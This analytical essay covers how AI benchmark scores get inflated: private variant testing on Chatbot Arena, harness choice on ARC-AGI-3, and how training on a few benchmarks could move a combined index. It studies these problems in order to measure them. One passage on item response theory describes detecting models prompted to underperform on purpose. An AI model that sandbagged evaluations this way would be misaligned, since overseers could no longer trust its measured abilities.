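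Real variants also differ in ability. Let $\sigma_d$ be the standard deviation of these true differences and $\sigma_e$ that of the error. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}$, and the best of them exceeds the average by $a_N$ times that amount. If both are normally distributed, a fraction $\sigma_d^2 / (\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2)$ of the excess is real and survives a retest. The rest disappears. For 27 variants and an error of 10 points:

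| True differences between variants ($\sigma_d$) | Best score above average | Part that survives a retest | Part that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 44.7 | 35.8 | 8.9 |

When the variants differ more, the developer gains more by picking the best one, and luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain. A large jump after private testing could therefore come from honest engineering. It could also mean that the developer found the variant best suited to that test, and retesting on the same test can't reveal this.

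### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, the LMArena leaderboard now known as Arena, voters write their own prompts and don't know which two models are answering. The site first used Elo ratings and later moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The software finds the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a logarithmic scale like Elo's. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if shared opponents connect them.

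In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in contests less often than commercial rivals.

Singh and colleagues found that providers could test several unreleased variants under anonymous names, see the scores, and release only the one they preferred, keeping the other scores private. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for vision models. No academic laboratory had any, and they concluded that only some companies knew they could do this. They also point to November 2024, when a Google model took first place, an OpenAI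 model replaced it six days later, and another Google model regained the lead the next day. Developing a model takes longer than a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

LMArena disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site can handle. It adds that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. In an earlier reply, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the operators said, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." This rule stops a company from advertising the score of a model it never releases, but the company can still pick the variant that scores best, because it sees the scores before deciding which model to release.

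To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from this noise. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the published intervals are 95% intervals, so at least part of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

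The two sides also disagree about how many points private testing adds. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants averaging 1200 points. They reported the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

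The formula for the best of $N$ explains much of the disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard error of about 5 points per score, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had confidence intervals of about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. With 27 identical variants, luck would therefore add about 10 points at LMArena's level of error and about 20 at Cohere's. The simulated gains are larger because they correspond to a spread of about 27 or 65 points, depending on which figure one uses. Differences that large between variants would mostly be real, so much of the simulated gain would remain on a retest.

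LMArena also argues that the bias quickly goes to zero as new users vote. But if the votes from testing stay in the rating, the bias shrinks only in proportion to their share of all votes. After 3,000 votes during testing and 2,000 after release, a bias of 11 points would still be about 7. Discarding the votes used to choose the variant would remove the bias at once.

### Who receives the data, and what training on it does

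Testing a model on the Arena also gives its provider real users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, since its own statistics put their share at 40.9%. The difference depends mostly on which models count as open, because the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

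Several policies made the shares unequal. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the small company Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Providers that run their own models see every prompt sent to those models, but providers whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Providers with more variants also get more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

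The data is more useful because users repeat some questions. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came in again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The kinds of question users ask change more slowly than their wording, so training on last month's prompts helps prepare a model for next month's contests.

Singh and colleagues tested how much that practice helps. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. They varied only the share of examples that came from Arena contests, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's collection of instruction, multilingual, mathematics and programming data. They tested the three models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

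| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled without any tuning of the training settings, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena and do not reflect broader improvement. The win-rate comparison is convincing, since all three models had the same amount of training. However, MMLU is a poor test of whether the improvement was general, because a model can become much better at answering open-ended questions without learning any of the facts MMLU covers. Testing the models on prompts from users who had never visited the Arena would have been more informative.

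LMArena objects that the result doesn't apply to the Arena itself because ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing its 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. That correlation compares different models, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained specifically on Arena data would improve by as much with human voters, particularly if some of the improvement comes from habits that GPT-4o scores highly. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but weaker evidence about how many places a model would gain on the leaderboard.

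Whether the gain counts as inflation depends on what the Arena is supposed to measure. Its operators wrote, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. This is reasonable for a company building a general chatbot. But a company that needs a model to analyze long contracts has less reason to value the improvement, because the Arena's users lean toward software developers and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters.

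Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. Open models disappeared more often than proprietary ones. If users' questions later change, a removed model's rating still reflects the old questions, as do its opponents' results against it. In a simulation with four models and a gradually changing task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

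### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena. Meta's launch announcement gave its score as 1417 and attributed it to an experimental chat version. Many people who tried the public model couldn't understand why it ranked so high. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the probable explanation was that Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality".

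LMArena said publicly that Meta should have been clearer about customizing the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the released version, which came 32nd. Luck can't explain a fall of 30 places, and a retest of the experimental version might well have confirmed its score. The score was misleading because users received a different model from the one that earned it. In the earlier formula, most of the difference came from $\sigma_d$.

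Arena has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score published at an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. A model tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes. LMArena's first proposal would have applied the label only when more than 10 variants had been tested in parallel. Once Arena starts testing a public model, neither Arena nor the provider can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends.

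These rules deal with the Maverick problem and reduce the effect of luck. But providers may still test multiple variants privately without disclosing how many they tested or the scores they discarded. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each provider to a fixed number of variants, such as three at a time. A reader who knew the number of variants and the size of the error could use the table of $a_N$ to estimate the likely gain from luck.

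### Luck at the top of a leaderboard

Even if every developer submitted only one model and published its score, the top score would probably be too high, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise has raised. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck raises the winning score, using each entry's results on individual tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they have data on 173 entries. They draw 268 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and rank the entries on that sample. They then subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. The difference is usually positive because the winner of a sample has usually been lucky in it. They repeat this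 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by $\sqrt{268/500}$ because small samples are noisier than the full test.

The samples have to be smaller than the benchmark so that an accidental lead isn't mistaken for a real one. If one of two equally good entries has scored slightly higher by chance, full-sized samples partly preserve its lead. In smaller samples, noise outweighs this gap, and the two entries trade places about as often as equally good entries should. Large, real gaps remain in samples of either size.

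Two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated effect of luck, 0.9 points, lowers both scores to 78.3%. This correction is small, but the top score rose 13 times during 2025 by a median of only 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the correction. Those seven may well have been real improvements, but the scores alone are weak evidence for them.

The same samples show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. For each system, Xu and colleagues calculated an interval containing at least 80% of its positions across the samples. Starting from the top, they then added systems to a group as long as all its intervals shared at least one position. The leading group contains 13 systems, all of which could plausibly be sixth. With 95% intervals, it contains 24. Huang similarly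 found that most pairs among the top ten could not be ranked.

Luck raises the top score more on benchmarks with fewer tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks and 19 models in its leading group. Halving the effect of luck requires about four times as many tasks.

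Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking entries on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation modeled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it reduced the error from 1.41 to 0.21. The correction works well on average, but it can be too large or too small in a particular case. It accounts only for luck among the entries on the leaderboard. If a company tested 27 variants and submitted one, the other 26 are missing from the data, and the true inflation is larger than the estimate.

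### One model, two test setups

Three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified use the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus. Two scored 79.2% and the third scored 76.8%. They differ in how long the model reasons and in the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. A developer can also raise a score by choosing among harnesses, and on some benchmarks that choice changes the score by far more than 2.4 points.

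ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people, so 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% with the standard harness.

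ARC Prize had already published a detailed comparison for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. The table is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI could choose among twelve scores for the same model, from 17.5% to 99.9%, and announced the highest in *GPT-6 Astra*. The choice of harness accounted for nearly all of that score's advantage. Choosing the best effort level within the adapted harness mattered little, because all six scores were within about three points of each other. The best run also cost less with the adapted harness (about $19,000) than with the standard one ($26,000).

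The two differ mainly in memory. OpenAI examined the problem in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

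OpenAI changed both features. Its harness kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and summarized old material that the official harness would have discarded. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in its own products.

### Whether an adapted setup reveals ability or adds it

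A harness can add ability. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which a hand-built harness enabled Claude Opus 4.6 to score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Apparently, the designers had worked out a strategy for the first game and the model was carrying it out. This is why ARC Prize originally excluded custom harnesses from its official results.

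OpenAI's adapted harness, by contrast, keeps the model's reasoning and summarizes old text, which are general features that contain no information about any game. These features also worked on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are not in the public set. The human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so preserving the model's reasoning makes the comparison with people fairer. On this evidence, most of the 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects ability that the model already had but could not use in the standard harness.

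ARC Prize reasonably answers that the standard harness tests something else. The harness gives the model all the information needed to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. Someone who believes that a general system should manage its own notes will see GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% as evidence of a weakness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under the same conditions, so the task is possible for current models. The adapted score is consistent with this view, because it shows how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays when its memory works as OpenAI designed it to.

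The harness in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* falls in between. It makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. This supplies a method that the model might not have chosen, but no facts about particular games. Whenever the first run scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran that game again with a different model or more reasoning and kept the higher score. They fixed this rule in advance and disclose it, but a rerun can only raise a game's score, so the result of about 99% isn't comparable with a score from a single run. The result also comes from the public games, which harness designers can see while they build.

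Researchers can find out what a harness contributes by building it using one set of games and testing it on another, as the Duke experiment did. A gain that carries over can't come from solutions to particular games. Testing several models with the same harness would also help. If weak models improve as much as strong ones, the harness probably accounts for much of the gain. But the harness isn't enough by itself to produce a high score. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings and maximum effort, although on different games.

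No setup treats all models equally. The adapted harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points and that of Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 47.7, from 49.8% to 97.5%. A minimal interface therefore disadvantages some models more than others, depending on how their developers trained them to use memory. But letting each company supply its own adapter favors companies with better engineers. That advantage matters to customers who will use the adapter, but it makes it harder for researchers to compare the models themselves.

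The choice can also reverse a ranking. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%. The table lists Gemini 4 Argon at its adapted score and GPT-5.6 at its standard one, so its entries are not all comparable. It shows OpenAI's score rising from 7.8% in July to 99.95% in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. Measured that way, the rise from 7.8% is still very large for two months, but about 37 points smaller than the table's.

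## How targeting a few benchmarks moves a combined ranking

The adapted harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on a single benchmark. Many leaderboards combine several benchmarks into one ranking, and the rule for combining them determines how far such a gain moves a model.

### Rules for combining scores

The simplest way to combine a model's scores is to average them, as MMLU does across its 57 subjects. A weighted index counts some benchmarks more than others, so a gain of $g$ points on a benchmark with weight $w$ raises the index by $wg$.

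Other rules use only the order of the models on each benchmark. Average rank is the mean of a model's ranks across the benchmarks. Mean win rate averages the share of models that a model equals or beats on each benchmark, and it produces the same order as average rank when there are no ties. Pairwise majority compares models two at a time, and the model that scores higher on more benchmarks wins. A model comes first if it wins or ties all of its comparisons.

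In this invented example, Model W gains 12 points on Benchmark 6 and nothing else changes:

| | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| Benchmark 2 | 62 | 59 | 60 |
| Benchmark 3 | 55 | 51 | 54 |
| Benchmark 4 | 61 | 64 | 60 |
| Benchmark 5 | 54 | 60 | 64 |
| Benchmark 6 | 58 | 55 | 50 → 62 |
| Average score | 60.0 | 59.5 | 59.0 → 61.0 |
| Average rank | 1.50 → 1.67 | 2.17 → 2.33 | 2.33 → 2.00 |

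W rises from last to first by average score, but only to second by average rank. A rise to 59 would have improved W's average rank just as much, because W only has to pass U's 58. U still wins under pairwise majority because it beats each of the others on four of the six benchmarks.

A different weakness of rank-based rules is that a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. HELM, the evaluation suite from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, originally used mean win rate because its tests are scored on different scales. Gordienko and colleagues recount that HELM's successor, HELM Capabilities, switched to average scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on the other models being compared.

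Suppose W has not yet made its gain and V's developer submits three copies of V, each a fraction of a point worse on every benchmark. The copies never beat V, so its average rank stays at 2.17. But they beat U on Benchmarks 4 and 5, so U's average rank worsens from 1.50 to 2.50, and V takes first place without improving. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, this would take a great many copies. Under pairwise majority, adding copies doesn't change which of two models wins, but the results can form a circle, with U beating V, V beating W and W beating U.

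### Training on test data as bribery

Gordienko and colleagues study these rules with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. They treat each dataset as a voter who ranks the models by score. A developer who deliberately trains on a dataset's test items is like someone who bribes a voter to move one candidate up. The voter keeps the other candidates in the same order, and the bribe costs the same however far the candidate moves. Election theorists call this shift bribery with all-or-nothing prices. The benchmark problem and the bribery problem are mathematically identical for any rule that uses only rankings and never lowers a model's combined rank because it moved up on one dataset.

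The study measures a leaderboard's robustness against a particular model by the smallest number of datasets that the model's developer must train on to put it in first place:

$$k = \min\{|S| : \text{training on the datasets in } S \text{ puts the model first}\}$$

With average scores, $k$ is easy to find. Let $m$ be the number of datasets, $\Delta$ the number of points by which the model's average trails the leader's, and $G_{(1)}, G_{(2)}, \dots$ the largest gains the model could make on individual datasets, in descending order. Then

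$$k_{\text{mean}} = \min\{k : G_{(1)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \ge m\Delta\}$$

Before its gain, W trailed U by one point on average, so it needed six more points in total. W could gain up to 50 points on Benchmark 6 alone, so $k$ is 1. Under average rank or pairwise majority, $k$ is 2, because U stays ahead if W trains on any one benchmark, but W comes first if it trains on two, such as Benchmarks 1 and 6.

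Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to target is NP-hard when the combined ranking uses average rank or mean win rate. No known method finds the exact answer quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This result protects a leaderboard very little because it concerns the worst cases, and a developer only has to solve the case at hand. The developer also doesn't need the set that takes the fewest resources, just one within its means. When every dataset takes the same resources, a fast algorithm finds a set with at most 1.5 times the minimum number of datasets, plus one. Real leaderboards are also small. One with 24 datasets has only about 16.8 million possible sets, which a laptop can check. Gordienko and colleagues calculated exact answers for more than 4,500 models, and all their computations took no more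 than about two hours on a MacBook Pro.

### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

The study covers two leaderboards. One has HELM's results for 22 models on MMLU, with each of the 57 subjects treated as a dataset. The other has the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BBH. The researchers assumed that training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100%. They also included a rule that ranks models by their median score. The table gives the median number of datasets needed, for all models and for the quarter with the highest average scores:

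| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH, all models | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to manipulate in every column. To take first place, a typical model must train on 78% of the MMLU subjects under mean win rate, compared with 28% under average score. The figures for the top quarter matter more in practice, because few developers would try to push a weak model into first place. On MMLU, two models besides the leader could take first place by average score after training on five subjects or fewer, but no challenger could do so by mean win rate.

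Choosing datasets carefully helps more on MMLU than on BBH. When models are ranked by average score, a typical developer who picks the datasets with the most room for improvement needs to target about 43% fewer MMLU subjects than if each offered only an average gain. On BBH, the reduction is about 19%.

The number of datasets is a poor measure of how much effort cheating takes. All of MMLU is a tiny amount of training data, so a developer willing to train on 16 subjects could train on all 57 with little extra effort, and a downloaded copy will probably include every subject anyway. The number is a better guide to the risk of getting caught, particularly on leaderboards that combine separate benchmarks, because each additional benchmark gives outsiders another chance to notice. It also shows how much an accidental leak of one or two benchmarks could distort a combined ranking.

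### Smaller gains and side effects

Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect score after training favors the developer. Soofi S, for example, was trained on reworded GPQA Diamond questions but scored only 43.4%. Perfect scores would also look suspicious.

Suppose a model scores 60 on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 70. The model needs 240 more points in total to catch up. That takes six tasks if training raises each score to 100, or twelve if training closes only half of the gap to 100. Falling short of 100 may matter less under mean win rate, because a model only has to beat its rivals on a task and gets no credit for the margin. The difference between the two rules could therefore be smaller in practice than in the table.

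The study also assumes that training on one dataset leaves the scores on all others unchanged. To see how much this matters, suppose that each task the developer trains on adds 40 points to its own score and changes the score on every untrained task by $s$ points. Reaching first place by average score then requires

$$40k + s\,k\,(24-k) \ge 240$$

If training on each task doesn't change scores on the others, $k$ is 6. If it adds one point to each of the others, $k$ falls to 4, and if it subtracts one point from each, $k$ rises to 10.

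Training that targets one benchmark can raise or lower scores on others. In *Soft contamination*, training on reworded programming problems raised scores on a second programming benchmark, while the Reddit flashcards in *Olmo 3* raised the MMLU score and slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Helpful side effects make first place easier to reach, but they also suggest that the model has learned something useful and that less of its rise is inflation. Harmful side effects make targeting less effective. Under mean win rate, losing a point on a benchmark does not lower a model's win rate if no rival is that close, but on a leaderboard as crowded as BBH's it could let many models overtake.

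### A ten-point gain on a current index

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models and combines nine benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Benchmark | Category | Weight | Tasks or questions | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | 91 | Yes |
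| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | 657 | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | 100 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | 132 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | 66 | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | 70 | No |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | 10% | 40 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 15% | 3,000 | Yes |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | 1,000 | No |

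These weights are fixed in advance, whereas some other indexes estimate theirs statistically from the scores. The company tries to choose difficult benchmarks that resemble real work. It dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 because leading models had nearly mastered it, and its version of CritPt, a physics benchmark, leaves out 30 questions that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. To make gaming harder, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of benchmarks with private tasks or answers to 40% in version 4.2 and raised it to 60% in version 5.

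Four benchmarks have the largest weight in the index, at 15% each. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode or Terminal-Bench-Science raises the index by 1.5 points. AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, which the index converts to a score with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000, so the same 1.5 points require a gain of 200 Elo. AA-Omniscience has two parts, accuracy at 10% and avoiding false answers at 5%, so a ten-point gain in accuracy alone raises the index by one point.

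Targeting one benchmark can change which model ranks first when the top scores are close, but it can't easily close a wide gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. An extra 1.5 points would probably have put GPT-6 Astra first, though the scores are rounded. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 50, would have needed more than 50 extra points on a single benchmark with a 15% weight to catch up with the leader.

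Some components are much easier to target than others. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that a model performs on a computer's command line, is the only one of the four largest components with public tasks. It has just 70 tasks, so each is worth 0.21 points on the index, as much as 21 questions in HLE-Diamond. A model can raise its Terminal-Bench-Science score by ten points by solving seven more tasks. Some of that gain could be luck, since the standard error of a score on 70 tasks can be as high as 6 points.

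Targeting two public benchmarks could have a much larger effect if training produced perfect scores. A hypothetical model with the same scores as Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, would start with 46 on the index, 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 37% on HLE-Diamond. Perfect scores on the two benchmarks would add 9.9 and 6.3 points, lifting the model to 62, ahead of every competitor. If training closed half the gap to a perfect score on each benchmark, the model would reach 54 and remain behind the top three.

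Private tasks make this kind of cheating harder, but they don't stop developers from training on similar material. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase and a public set of questions for AA-Omniscience, and developers can use either to learn the format.

Artificial Analysis's own revisions to its index can move a model's score by as much as a ten-point gain on one benchmark would. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated its grading, which changed most models' index scores by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7. The next month, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, but Artificial Analysis reported a tie at 53 after version 4.3 replaced one benchmark and upgraded another. Raschka (2026) cautions that differences between index scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

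The overall winner also depends partly on the weights, because six different models led the nine benchmarks when version 5 launched. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes with different weights for users in particular professions. In its finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its share of the main index.

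## Inferring capability factors from many benchmark scores

Researchers can estimate an index's weights from how scores on different benchmarks vary together across models, rather than choosing the weights by judgment as Artificial Analysis does. If models that do well on one mathematics test usually do well on the others, a single ability may explain all the results. An unobserved ability inferred this way is called a latent capability factor. The approach is attractive for studying inflation because it requires neither new questions nor access to the models. A developer who targets one benchmark should raise that score without raising the others, so the gain should stand out.

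### The factor model

Factor analysis dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman used it to study human intelligence. In the version that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes for AI, tasks take the place of test questions and language models take the place of people. For one language model, the equation is

$$x = \Lambda z + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of the model's scores on $p$ benchmarks. Researchers usually standardize them, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. $z$ is a shorter list of the model's levels of $k$ capabilities, which nobody observes directly. $\Lambda$ is a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each capability. Its entries, called loadings, are the gain in score per unit of capability. The residuals, $e$, are the parts of the scores that the capabilities don't explain.

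In the earlier sum, familiarity, contamination, selection and noise were separate from capability. Here, each goes into $e$ if it affects only one benchmark. Anything that raises scores on several benchmarks together counts as capability, because the method uses only shared variation as evidence of capability.

To see how loadings can come from scores alone, take one capability with a standard deviation of 1. The equation then implies that the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Three correlations are therefore enough to find three loadings:

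$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

If all three correlations are 0.64, each loading is 0.8. With more benchmarks, no set of loadings fits every correlation exactly, so software finds the set that fits best.

With two or more capabilities, the correlations no longer determine a unique set of factors. Replacing the factors with mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings to match gives exactly the same predicted scores. Researchers usually choose the version in which each benchmark loads heavily on as few factors as possible, a step known as rotation, and then name each factor after the benchmarks that load on it. A name such as "reasoning" is therefore the researchers' interpretation, and a different set of benchmarks could suggest a different name.

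### Two related methods

Principal component analysis, which Zhang and colleagues used to show that prepared scores were nearly rank one, also reduces many scores to a few numbers, but it has no separate term for effects specific to each benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compares it to a factor model in which $e$ is zero. If an oddly worded instruction lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, part of that effect goes into the components.

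The two methods also report different percentages for the same data. If six benchmarks each load 0.8 on one factor, that factor accounts for 64% of the total variance (0.8 squared) and all of the variance the benchmarks share. The first principal component accounts for 70% of the total because it includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark. A reader comparing a "70% factor" with a "90% factor" therefore has to check which method and which kind of variance each study used.

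Item response theory works with individual questions. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains, it treats each response as the result of the respondent's ability and the question's difficulty and discrimination. A common form for multiple-choice questions is

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is difficulty, $a$ is discrimination (how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models) and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly. On a four-option question with $a=1$ and $b=0$, a model with an ability of −1 answers correctly 45% of the time, a model at 0 does so 62.5% of the time, and a model at 1 does so 80% of the time.

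Data on individual questions let researchers check whether a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is plausible. A model that misses easy questions but answers hard ones correctly doesn't fit the equation well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that statistics measuring this kind of misfit detected at least 80% of models that the researchers had prompted to underperform selectively. These statistics might also flag a model that had memorized a few hard questions, though that is a different problem from deliberate underperformance. If a model has memorized the whole test, its pattern may look normal.

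### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply factor analysis to language models. It used results for 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 HELM tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers named them comprehension (33%), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Larger models tended to do better on all three, but instruction-tuned models did better on reasoning and worse on language modeling (predicting ordinary text).

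Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models have more than one underlying capability. Their evidence was weak because they had almost as many tasks as models. Their comparative fit index, which measures how well the equation reproduces the observed correlations, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced a similar grouping of tasks.

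Later studies have more often found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks.

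Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Parallel analysis, a standard rule that keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than factors extracted from random numbers would, kept one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance.

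Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but the sample was small enough that the drop could be due to chance. Zhu cautions that the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are generally better.

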